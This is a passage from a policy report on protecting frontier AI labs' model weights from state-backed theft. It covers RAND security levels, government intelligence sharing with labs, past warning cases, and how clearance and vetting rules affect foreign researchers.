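| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state, in a standard operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million | SL4 |
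| OC5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider counts as OC3 even with little money or skill, because access makes up for the lack of both. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but run only a handful at OC5. Country X's plot against the invented Lab A is at least OC4, because an intelligence service has recruited a technician and prepared new internet addresses for the stolen files.

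Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. SL2 mostly means doing ordinary security thoroughly. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the lab runs a program to detect insider threats. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defense. SL5 has eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are being used to serve customers.

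The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

### Where the labs stand

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put AI companies below SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the labs broadly at SL3.

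The latest estimate comes from security reviews that the Financial Times described on December 4, 2026. Their main finding was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has enough protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3.

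These judgments are rough, and some come from people who want labs to spend more on security, but they agree fairly well, and recent incidents make them easy to believe. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three at Anthropic. In March 2026 a badly configured website system revealed the existence of the Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They had far fewer resources than an OC4 attacker.

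Anthropic has also adopted some defenses closer to SL4. It lets only approved programs run on certain systems and limits how much data can leave its network, though RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit.

### What the highest level would take

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what SL5 would look like in practice. The draft, written with advice from security staff at several labs, puts the weights in "weight enclaves". These are isolated groups of machines, each inside a single building, that run only code the lab has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights from leaving over the network even if every other defense failed. Large files would have to leave on encrypted drives. The buildings would follow many of the rules for SCIFs, and nobody could work alone in the most sensitive areas.

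A lab could not run an ordinary chatbot from such a network, because the network has no outside connection. The draft is mainly for labs whose most valuable models do AI research internally. Its goal is for labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give longer estimates in *AI Security Priorities*. They think labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three, but SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale secure data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo also wants agencies to collect intelligence specifically on threats to AI, send labs emergency reports and grant key staff security clearances faster, but these measures are only one part of a plan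 that also covers chips, software, staff and buildings.

On any of these timetables, labs will hold very valuable models behind SL3 or SL4 defenses for several years. This is the best argument for sharing intelligence now, since the government can send a warning long before a lab can build a new data center. At SL5, the top level, intelligence is also partly an ingredient of security rather than a substitute for it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for that level without the government's files.

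### What agencies know that labs don't

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that plans its defenses from press reports and court cases will therefore underestimate its most dangerous opponents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have.

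This is good evidence that agencies know a lot about state hacking, but weaker evidence that they know much about plots against AI labs, because agencies mostly find what they are told to look for.

Commercial firms sometimes know more than the government. The security company FireEye discovered the Russian code in SolarWinds' updates after the hackers had spent months unnoticed inside several federal agencies. In June 2023, by contrast, the State Department noticed strange activity in its email and told Microsoft, which then found that Chinese hackers had been forging logins with a stolen Microsoft key. By then the hackers had copied about 60,000 of the department's emails. But the department had spotted the activity in ordinary logs, which any large customer could have bought.

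Labs can also learn a good deal from each other, which is why *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the proposed AI ISAC include frontier developers. If one country's hackers tried the same technique on three labs, the first lab to detect them could warn the other two without help from an intelligence agency.

The agencies' main advantage over security firms is in learning about an adversary's intentions and people. A security firm can study the malware left on a victim's network, but it can't lawfully tap a foreign service's phones or recruit somebody who attends its planning meetings. So the first premise is strong for intelligence about a technician whom a foreign service has recruited, or about a plan to steal a model before June. It is much weaker for hostile internet addresses and malicious software, which make up most of what the existing programs distribute.

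### Warnings that changed a company's defenses

The case most like Lab A's involves GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. In June 2017 one of its engineers gave a talk at a university in Nanjing, at the invitation of people secretly working with Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. The FBI approached the company later that year. GE and the engineer agreed to cooperate, and the FBI took over the correspondence with Xu, using harmless material that GE had approved. Xu asked for more and traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer. Police arrested him there on April 1, 2018. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022.

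All four premises held. The government knew about the approach, it told the company before the serious theft, the company could act, and Xu didn't get the engine designs he was after. The FBI was willing to use the case in court, which helped, because an agency that wanted to keep listening to Xu's service for years might have preferred to say nothing.

Microsoft got a very different warning in early 2017. According to press accounts, NSA learned that somebody had stolen its tools for exploiting a flaw in Windows, and told the company about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix on March 14. The thieves published the tools a month later, and on May 12 other hackers used them in the WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The fix protected customers who had installed it, but the warning didn't help hospitals that hadn't updated their machines. Agencies also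 have their own reasons to keep secrets from companies. NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before disclosing it.

CISA also warns organizations that ransomware gangs have entered their systems and are about to lock their files. It sent more than 1,200 such notices in 2023. The tips behind them come largely from researchers and companies, so they need no declassification and CISA can warn the victim within hours.

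### Warnings that came late or went unused

In November 2023 the FBI told the public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that hackers were on its network. The hackers belonged to the Chinese group Volt Typhoon and had been there for more than 300 days. The utility rearranged its network to make what the hackers had learned less useful, and reported no loss of sensitive customer data. The warning was still useful because the hackers seemed to be preparing for a future attack on the power supply. An AI lab would need a warning much sooner, because hackers who have copied its model weights don't need to return.

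The FBI was much quicker with the Democratic National Committee, but its warning barely helped. An agent called in September 2015 to say Russian hackers had broken in. The call went to a technology contractor, who wasn't sure the agent was genuine and found nothing in a brief search. The FBI kept calling for months, but the committee's leaders didn't grasp the problem until the following spring. By then a second group of Russian hackers had got in, and WikiLeaks published thousands of the committee's emails that July.

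Equifax, the credit-reporting company, received a warning that was early, unclassified and easy to understand. On March 8, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security alerted it and others to a serious flaw in widely used web software. The next day, Equifax's security team told more than 400 employees to fix the flaw within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on one old system, and the company's scans didn't detect the flaw there. Hackers began stealing data through that system on May 13, and Equifax didn't notice until July 29. The hackers took the records of about 147 million people. Prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

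Equifax didn't know which of its machines needed repair, and the committee had nobody ready to take the call. Classification played no part in either failure. A frontier lab should handle such a call better, partly because of the former intelligence officers Constantin found working at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clear that a lab would do better than Equifax at finding one forgotten server.

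These cases can't show how often warnings work. Agencies like to publicize their successes, and official inquiries examine major failures, but nobody publicizes the ordinary warning that a company reads, finds unhelpful and forgets.

### How much time a warning has

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A warning about a flaw may therefore be out of date before an official clears it for release.

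Intelligence about people and plans stays useful for longer. By RAND's definitions, an OC4 operation involves roughly 100 people working for a year, so it takes time to prepare and gives an agency many chances to notice it. Country X's service had to choose a target, find a technician with access, recruit him and set up somewhere to send the files. The agency had three months to warn Lab A, which is more than enough if officials already know whom to call and what they may say.

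### A rough calculation

The chance that a useful warning gets through is the product of several smaller chances. Nobody has measured them, so the following numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. They concern one serious attempt by a state to steal a lab's weights:

- 0.5 that an agency holds a relevant warning;
- 0.4 that the agency can release it in a form the lab may use;
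- 0.5 that the released warning arrives in time;
- 0.6 that the lab can then act on it.

Each number assumes the steps before it succeeded. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the lab gets a usable warning in 6 percent of cases. The fourth premise reduces this further. If acting on a warning stops the theft half the time, and the thieves find another way in the other half, intelligence sharing prevents 3 percent of the thefts that would have happened without it.

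Preventing even 3 percent of thefts may be worth paying for. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage and has a 10 percent chance of happening next year, that reduction is worth $30 million a year. A few cleared staff and some time in an FBI office cost far less, at least before counting any effect on hiring and research.

On these numbers, a given increase would help most if it went to the chance of release, because that is the lowest of the probabilities being multiplied. Adding 0.2 to it, from 0.4 to 0.6, raises the result from 6 to 9 percent. Adding 0.2 to the chance that an agency knows, or to the chance that the warning arrives in time, raises the result to 8.4 percent. Adding 0.2 to the chance that the lab can act raises it to 8 percent.

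These differences are too small to settle much when the inputs are guesses. The effort and resources needed to improve each link are a better guide. Raising the chance that an agency knows about a plot requires more spies and more intercepted calls, which leaves less attention for other threats. Raising the chance of release mostly requires officials to change their habits. A 48-hour deadline for producing a usable version, together with a few people at each lab who already have clearances, would probably improve both release and timing. If release rose to 0.6 and timing to 0.7, the result would be 12.6 percent, about double the original estimate. Release therefore looks like the link most worth improving.

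However, an agency can raise the chance of release by removing everything useful from a report, which does no good. The table applies the same method to the three versions of Lab A's report, keeping 0.5 for knowing and 0.5 for timing. The other numbers are again invented.

| Version of the report | Chance of release | Chance that the lab can act | Usable warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, naming the technician | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2% |
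| Secret, mentioning a maintenance contractor in Nevada | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Unclassified, about contractors in general | 0.9 | 0.1 | About 2% |

The middle version works best because it keeps enough detail to act on without directly revealing the source. An agency that counted only how many warnings it sent would always choose the unclassified version instead.

### Secrets or basic defenses

Critics of intelligence sharing can point out that labs still fail at much simpler security tasks. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a great deal, but they overwhelmingly agreed that labs need modern, well-built security foundations, which let a security team see what is happening on its systems and respond. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the theft of research ideas rather than weights, found several routes that even an OC1 amateur could use, such as exposed passwords, badly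 configured systems and former employees. They blame these routes mostly on the defender's own mistakes.

A rough comparison supports the critics. If states made ten serious attempts on a lab over several years, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the lab could expect three thefts. Warnings that prevented 3 percent of those thefts would reduce the expected number to 2.91. Better basic defenses that cut each attempt's chance of success to 20 percent would reduce it to two. Defenses also work against every attempt, including the many that no agency hears about.

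A single warning also covers only one route. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and stresses that strong defenses against one don't make up for weak defenses against another. If Lab A bars the technician from its data center, Country X can still try dozens of others. The warning would still help, because recruiting a replacement takes time and Lab A's model goes on sale in June. Xu's arrest presumably also made his colleagues more careful about traveling to Belgium.

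But the comparison leaves out the main benefit of intelligence, which is showing a lab where to spend its money. A lab can't defend equally well against all 38 routes, and outside experts can't reliably rank them. RAND's interviewees disagreed especially about "side-channel" attacks, which include picking up the stray signals that TEMPEST shielding blocks, and about how easily states can get large numbers of unknown software flaws. An agency may well know whether Country X uses side-channel attacks on companies. If Country X does, shielding the server rooms is worth the money, and if not, the lab can spend that money on checking contractors.

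Such knowledge could matter far more than warnings about particular plots. If it let the lab hold each attempt's chance of success to 15 percent instead of 20 on the same budget, the lab would expect 1.5 thefts instead of two, a bigger gain than from all the specific warnings combined. It is also easier to release, because a general statement about a foreign service's habits exposes its source less than a technician's name does. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the AI Security Center could give labs unclassified information about the methods states use against their staff.

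Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second in importance among possible ways to improve AI security, behind a national strategy to deter theft, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They didn't treat sharing and basic defenses as alternatives. The ranking came from a workshop with 14 participants, and the category includes labs telling each other about incidents, so it doesn't show support for classified briefings in particular. Some of the people who wrote the paper also work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to labs.

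Basic defenses should still come first, partly because intelligence is of little use without them. A lab that gets a hostile address from NSA needs old logs to check whether any of its machines has already contacted it. If the FBI names a technician, the lab needs to know which rooms and machines that person can access. Limits on outgoing data also give warnings more time to arrive. Over a fast connection, a thief can copy a model within hours, which is less time than most agencies need to arrange a meeting. At 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes takes more than 18 days, so even a fairly slow warning could arrive before the copy is complete.

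## Clearance rules and foreign researchers

In the United States, only citizens can hold a personnel clearance. Frontier labs employ many people who aren't citizens, so a classified warning can arrive in time but not reach anyone allowed to read it. The rule comes from Executive Order 12968 of 1995, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, and it excludes even permanent residents with green cards. It would bar a Canadian who has run a lab's servers for eight years, while a colleague born in Shanghai who recently became an American citizen could be considered.

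### The exception for non-citizens

An agency can sometimes give a non-citizen access to classified information under a Limited Access Authorization. The rules in the eCFR limit this to rare cases in which a specific government contract urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no citizen who could do the work is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency has to approve the authorization.

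DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* lists further conditions. The company needs either a written decision that the information may be shared with a foreign national or an export license from the State Department. It also needs an approved technology control plan, which sets out who may access what information. The foreign national undergoes the kind of investigation used for Top Secret clearances, but may not access anything classified above Secret. The authorization covers a single project and expires when that project ends.

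This exception doesn't cover intelligence information, so it is nearly useless for threat intelligence. In the invented Lab A example, the shorter of the two classified reports was only Secret, but the Canadian couldn't read it even with an authorization because it came from an intelligence agency. Non-citizens also can't get temporary clearances.

The same rules require cleared companies to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need classified access. A lab that wanted someone on every night shift who could take a classified call from NSA would therefore have a reason to put citizens in those jobs, even if non-citizens were better at them.

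### Citizens with foreign ties

Citizenship makes a person eligible for a clearance, but officials then weigh the applicant's ties abroad under government-wide guidelines. Dual citizenship, foreign birth and relatives overseas don't automatically disqualify anyone, according to ClearanceJobs' *Guideline C and Security Clearances* (2026), which comes from lawyers who represent applicants. Since June 2017, people with clearances have been able to keep foreign passports and, within limits, use them (ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017)).

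An applicant's relatives are often a bigger obstacle than a foreign passport. Officials ask whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant through them, so the relatives' location matters a great deal. An engineer whose parents are retired teachers in Toronto has little to worry about, but if the parents live in Shanghai, the engineer has to persuade officials that Chinese intelligence couldn't apply pressure through them, which is hard to prove. The guideline on *Foreign Influence* also covers large investments abroad and sharing a home with someone who creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure, even if that person is American.

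People with clearances must also report personal trips abroad and close and continuing contact with foreign citizens. At a lab, that contact could include many of their colleagues. People can lose a clearance for failing to report a holiday abroad, even though they would rarely lose it over the trip itself.

These questions can take a long time to settle. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00668* (Lokey Anderson, 2026), a contractor's employee applied in August 2023 but didn't receive the government's objections, which concerned foreign influence and foreign preference, until July 2025. The judge ruled in May 2026, 33 months after the application. This is much slower than normal because most cases never reach a judge, but a lab with many naturalized staff would have a disproportionate number of cases like this one.

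### How Britain decides

British vetting depends much more on how long a person has lived in the country. Officials check police, credit and MI5 records, which contain little about someone who arrived last year. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) says applicants may need between three and ten years of residence, depending on the level, though a shorter stay is "not necessarily a bar". Officials also ask about nationality and foreign connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with Britain. But UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, says that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". The intelligence agencies are among the employers that still reserve jobs for British citizens.

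The two most relevant UK clearance levels are the Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material. According to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), a Security Check took about a month on average and Developed Vetting about three to six months, though the guidance gives these figures as approximate minimums. The guidance covers international contracts, for which Britain vets non-British staff only if they are doing NATO work and have lived in the UK for five consecutive years.

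A French engineer who has lived in London for six years could probably get a Security Check if a job required one. If she had spent those years in San Francisco, she could not get an American clearance, even with a green card. But residence rules exclude people too. A British citizen who has just returned from a decade in California might wait longer for Developed Vetting than a colleague who never left.

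Britain also has a way to share secret material quickly with someone who has no clearance. The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance allows "exceptional supervised access" to Secret assets, with written authorization, for a person who has passed only the baseline checks on identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. This would suit a lab whose night-shift manager is, for example, a Dutch citizen without clearance.

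### What this could mean for Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London headquarters could use the British system. It would need a Facility Security Clearance to keep secrets on its own premises. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance* (2024) sets conditions that resemble the American ones. The company needs a sponsor, which can be a government body, a cleared supplier, a foreign government with a security agreement, or an organization such as NATO. At least half of the directors, or of the British management board, must be British and live in Britain. The people who run security must also be British, although dual nationals qualify. Each site needs its own clearance.

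DeepMind may already be cleared, but outsiders can't tell, because Britain's Ministry of Defence treats a company's clearance as sensitive information and forbids suppliers to publicize it. A lab that only wants its staff vetted can use a lighter accreditation. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) normally requires only one British director living in Britain for this, but the company must have a contract with the ministry or its international equivalent, or belong to their supply chain. Britain therefore has much the same problem as the United States, where access depends on having a contract that has nothing to do with protecting model weights.

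AI developers could also place staff in government through a scheme called Industry 100. It belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organizations defend their networks. Companies lend the NCSC staff for between one day a week and one day a month, and keep paying their salaries. Everyone on the scheme needs a Security Check. The NCSC reported 160 participants in October 2025 and said it had added expertise in AI. Its own teams rated more than 80 percent of the participants as at least valuable, though teams have little reason to criticize staff they get for free.

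In principle, the French engineer could join. She would work at the center one day a week and learn how state hackers operate and whom to call in an emergency. But she couldn't take a secret warning back to DeepMind without permission, any more than an American reserve officer could take one back to OpenAI. A Security Check also wouldn't entitle her to see all secret intelligence. Britain marks some intelligence for British eyes only, and the United States decides which countries' citizens may see the intelligence it shares. If an American agency learned of a plot against DeepMind, it might tell a British security chief but not a French engineer.

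The American government may also want to act before Britain does. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request was about models rather than intelligence, and the official who defended it said the labs were "American companies". DeepMind has an American parent and a British headquarters, so each government could reasonably expect the other to warn the company.

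### How many researchers are foreign

The most quoted figure, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) takes from CSET, is that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, so it isn't the share who couldn't get a clearance. Nearly everyone born in the United States is a citizen, so at most roughly 70 percent of these researchers were non-citizens. The true share was probably well below that, since about half of all immigrants in the United States are citizens.

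AI researchers are younger than most immigrants, and becoming a citizen takes years. People on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science. Those who stay must get a green card and then normally spend five years as permanent residents before becoming citizens. Chinese and Indian applicants wait longest for green cards because the law limits each country's share. Someone who came from China for a doctorate in 2016 may well be a senior researcher at a lab by now and still not be a citizen.

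Just Security also cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences were undergraduates in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. That figure is a poor guide to who works at American labs, because many authors at those conferences work in China, and you can't tell people's citizenship from where they went to college.

No lab publishes the share of its staff who aren't citizens, but visa records give a partial view of Anthropic. The government approved 219 people at the company for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). That equals about 4 percent of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes,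 2026). Some of the 219 will have left, but the count omits green-card holders, people on other visas and staff outside the United States. The real share of non-citizens is almost certainly higher than 4 percent, and among researchers it could be many times higher.

### Three ways to staff a lab of 5,000

The effect of the citizenship rule depends mostly on how many people need clearances. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, Lab A has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500, or 30 percent, aren't US citizens. Its security team has 150 people, 20 percent of them non-citizens. Another 800 people, mostly researchers and engineers, have access to the model weights, and 45 percent of them are non-citizens. The example also assumes that 5 percent of the citizens who apply don't get a clearance, because they have debts or relatives abroad or because they give up.

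| Who must have a clearance | Posts | Non-citizens shut out | Citizens who don't get one | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cell of 20 | 20 | None lose a job, but all 1,500 are ineligible | 1, whom the lab replaces | 20 |
| The whole security team | 150 | 30 | 6 | 114 |
| Everyone who can reach the weights | 800 | 360 | 22 | 418 |

Restricting the cell to citizens would change little about who Lab A puts in it. If the lab would otherwise have filled the cell in the same proportions as its security team, four of the 20 members would have been non-citizens, and the lab has to choose four other people. This could be a problem if one of the four is the only person who really understands the servers in Nevada, but the lab could still ask that engineer to block an address or check a log without explaining why. The cell is roughly the small cleared core that Hersman proposes for her center.

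If Lab A required everyone on its security team to hold a clearance, the team would lose 36 people, almost a quarter of its members. They could stay at the lab but would have to move to work that doesn't involve classified information. Security engineers who know a lab's systems are hard to replace, so the lab might be less safe for some months.

Under the widest rule, 382 of the 800 people, or 48 percent, would lose access to the weights. If 60 percent of the group were non-citizens, 496 would lose access. Lab A couldn't adopt such a rule through ordinary clearances, because a company may request them only for the minimum number of employees it needs for its contracts and may not build up what the regulation calls a "cache" of cleared staff. Lab A also wouldn't need the rule to receive threat intelligence. The rule would take effect only under something like Arnold's plan for military-grade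 security, in which everyone working on the riskiest models has a clearance.

Unlike clearance rules, export controls generally treat green-card holders like citizens. If 120 of the 360 non-citizens with access to the weights had green cards, an export rule that required licenses for foreigners would affect the other 240. The June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a rule of this kind, and it also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. A group of cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the ban, saying the ban could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Just Security reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

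### What happened after the China Initiative

A lab can't count the people who never apply, unlike those it has to move. The best evidence on these missing applicants comes from universities. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against professors for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. Several of those cases failed, and the department ended the program in February 2022.

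In 2023 the sociologist Yu Xie and four colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent on the faculties of American universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that had campaigned against the initiative, ran it online between December 2021 and March 2022. It asked how safe and welcome they felt, whether they worried about working with people in China, and whether they had thought of leaving. The results were striking:

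- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers;
- 42 percent were afraid to conduct research;
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45 percent of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them;
- 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

These percentages probably overstate the fear among all such scientists, because worried people are more likely to answer a survey about it. The survey has no earlier round to compare with, and it ran during a wave of anti-Asian violence that frightened many of the same people. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. But Xie's team also tracked affiliations in published papers and found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The rise began long before the initiative, and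 China was spending heavily on its own universities, so the initiative can explain only part of it.

In 2024 the economist Britta Glennon and three colleagues made a better comparison by measuring ethnically Chinese students and scientists against others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. These effects are far smaller than the survey might suggest, and they come from the whole deterioration in relations, including visa policy, rather than from the initiative alone.

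Some evidence on AI in particular is reassuring. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. Researchers established at the top of the field don't seem to leave easily, but the students who might have replaced them are probably easier to deter.

None of this research measures the effect of clearances at a company. Being ineligible for a cell of 20 doesn't expose an engineer to prosecution, and frontier labs pay far more than universities. Few researchers seem likely to turn down a job because the security chief has a clearance they can't get. A rule that ended 360 people's access to the weights would have effects much closer to those of the China Initiative, because a large group of researchers would see that their employer doesn't trust them with the work they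 came to do.

Visa policy makes any new list of foreign staff more worrying. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that its political positions could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". No such action has been reported, but a company that expects one might hesitate to send the government its employees' names and nationalities for vetting, even if the vetting would help.

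### What employers may ask

American law also limits what a lab can do by itself. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting people because of their citizenship status. This rule protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent green-card holders, but not people on H-1B visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin and protects visa holders too, so a lab that refused everybody from one country could violate it even if the lab called the policy a security measure. The federal appeals court that covers California has also read an older civil rights law as forbidding discrimination against people because they aren't citizens.

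An employer may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it, and Title VII has an exception for jobs with national security requirements. Lab A may therefore reserve the 20 posts that need a clearance for citizens, but it may not reserve all 150 security jobs just because 20 of them involve secrets. It is unclear whether a voluntary partnership under NSPM-11 would count as a contract that requires citizenship. An agency that wants a partner to use only citizens should probably write that requirement into a formal agreement and limit it to the posts that need it.

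Companies that guess at what export-control rules require can face discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department said the company's export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The department sued SpaceX the same year for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, but dropped the case in 2025.

California also makes background checks harder. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must explain the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because they don't want to give a suspected spy the assessment. Just Security suggests that government vetting under NSPM-11 could avoid this,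 because the lab would get only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs.

### Vetting by risk

Just Security argues that labs should judge people by their contacts, conduct and access rather than their nationality. Firms that handle weapons technology already do something similar. Under one American arms-export rule, nationality alone doesn't bar certain foreign employees from technical data. Their employer can instead screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing ties to officials.

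Most staff at a lab would need only a check of their work status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help build weapons, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, with continuing checks afterwards. Unlike a citizenship rule, these checks could also apply to citizens at Lab A. The lab would look closely at a naturalized engineer whose brother works for Country X's government, and at an American with large gambling debts.

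Nationality still matters, because under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco counts as an export to that person's country. Companies can show some of it to citizens of partner countries without a license, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens, and for military technology the government's policy is to deny them licenses. Just Security therefore proposes keeping some employees out of work such as tests that try to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for everything else.

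### The case for stricter rules

Some people want to go much further, including Humans First, a conservative-led group that included visa restrictions in its AI platform in October 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. The security argument is that even an honest researcher may give in to pressure from a foreign government. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and an officer who wants help can visit an engineer's parents. A lab can't check police files in Shanghai, and American officials can't do it very well either. Since a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, even a small difference in risk could matter.

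A rough calculation shows how strong the argument is. Suppose that 80 of the 800 people with access to Lab A's weights are citizens of Country X, and that its intelligence service would recruit one in 200 of them, against one in 2,000 of everyone else. The expected number of recruits is 0.4 among the 80 and 0.36 among the other 720. Removing access from the 80, a tenth of the group, would therefore cut the expected number of recruits by just over half, which a lab with weights worth billions of dollars couldn't dismiss.

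But the same numbers count against a rule that excludes all non-citizens. Excluding the other 280 would remove only another 0.14 expected recruits, though it would affect more than three times as many people. The rule would bar the Canadian but keep a naturalized citizen whose parents live in Country X's capital. The service would also adapt by recruiting citizens. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were native-born citizens with clearances, though that is partly because only citizens had access to the secrets they sold. Country X's recruit at Lab A works for the cooling firm, so no rule about the lab's own employees would apply to him.

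The choice between vetting by risk and banning Country X's citizens depends on how well vetting can identify the riskier people among the 80. Suppose nearly all of the extra risk lies with 40 who have close family or official contacts at home. Moving those 40 would remove about half of the danger while the other 40 kept their jobs. If vetting can't find them, because the service has told its recruits what to leave off the form, the ban looks better. Labs can't test how well vetting works, but American agencies could check how many people caught working for foreign services had contacts that a careful questionnaire would have found. The agencies could publish the answer without naming anyone.

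## Openness and research culture

If only 20 people at the hypothetical Lab A get security clearances, its foreign researchers keep their jobs, but the secrecy that comes with those clearances would still affect others at the lab. It could limit what staff publish and which decisions managers can explain. It could also make careless security harder to expose and leave the lab relying on an agency whose information it can't check.

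### What cleared staff may publish

The nondisclosure agreement that comes with access to classified information, Standard Form 312, binds people for life. Anyone unsure whether something is classified has to ask an official before disclosing it. People admitted to compartmented intelligence sign a second agreement, Form 4414, which adds prepublication review. They must send the government anything they plan to publish, even a novel, if it contains such intelligence, describes activities related to it, or might derive from it. The government promises to answer within 30 working days.

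Suppose Lab A's security chief reads the Top Secret report about the technician. Three years later the chief has left the lab and wants to give a conference talk on contractors in data centers. The talk uses only press reports, but its subject is so close to the secret that the chief should probably submit it for review. If the reviewers cut a paragraph, the chief can't tell the audience why it is missing. Many people in the chief's position would choose another subject.

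People can be penalized even if they reveal no secrets. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without sending it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take everything Snepp had earned from the book.

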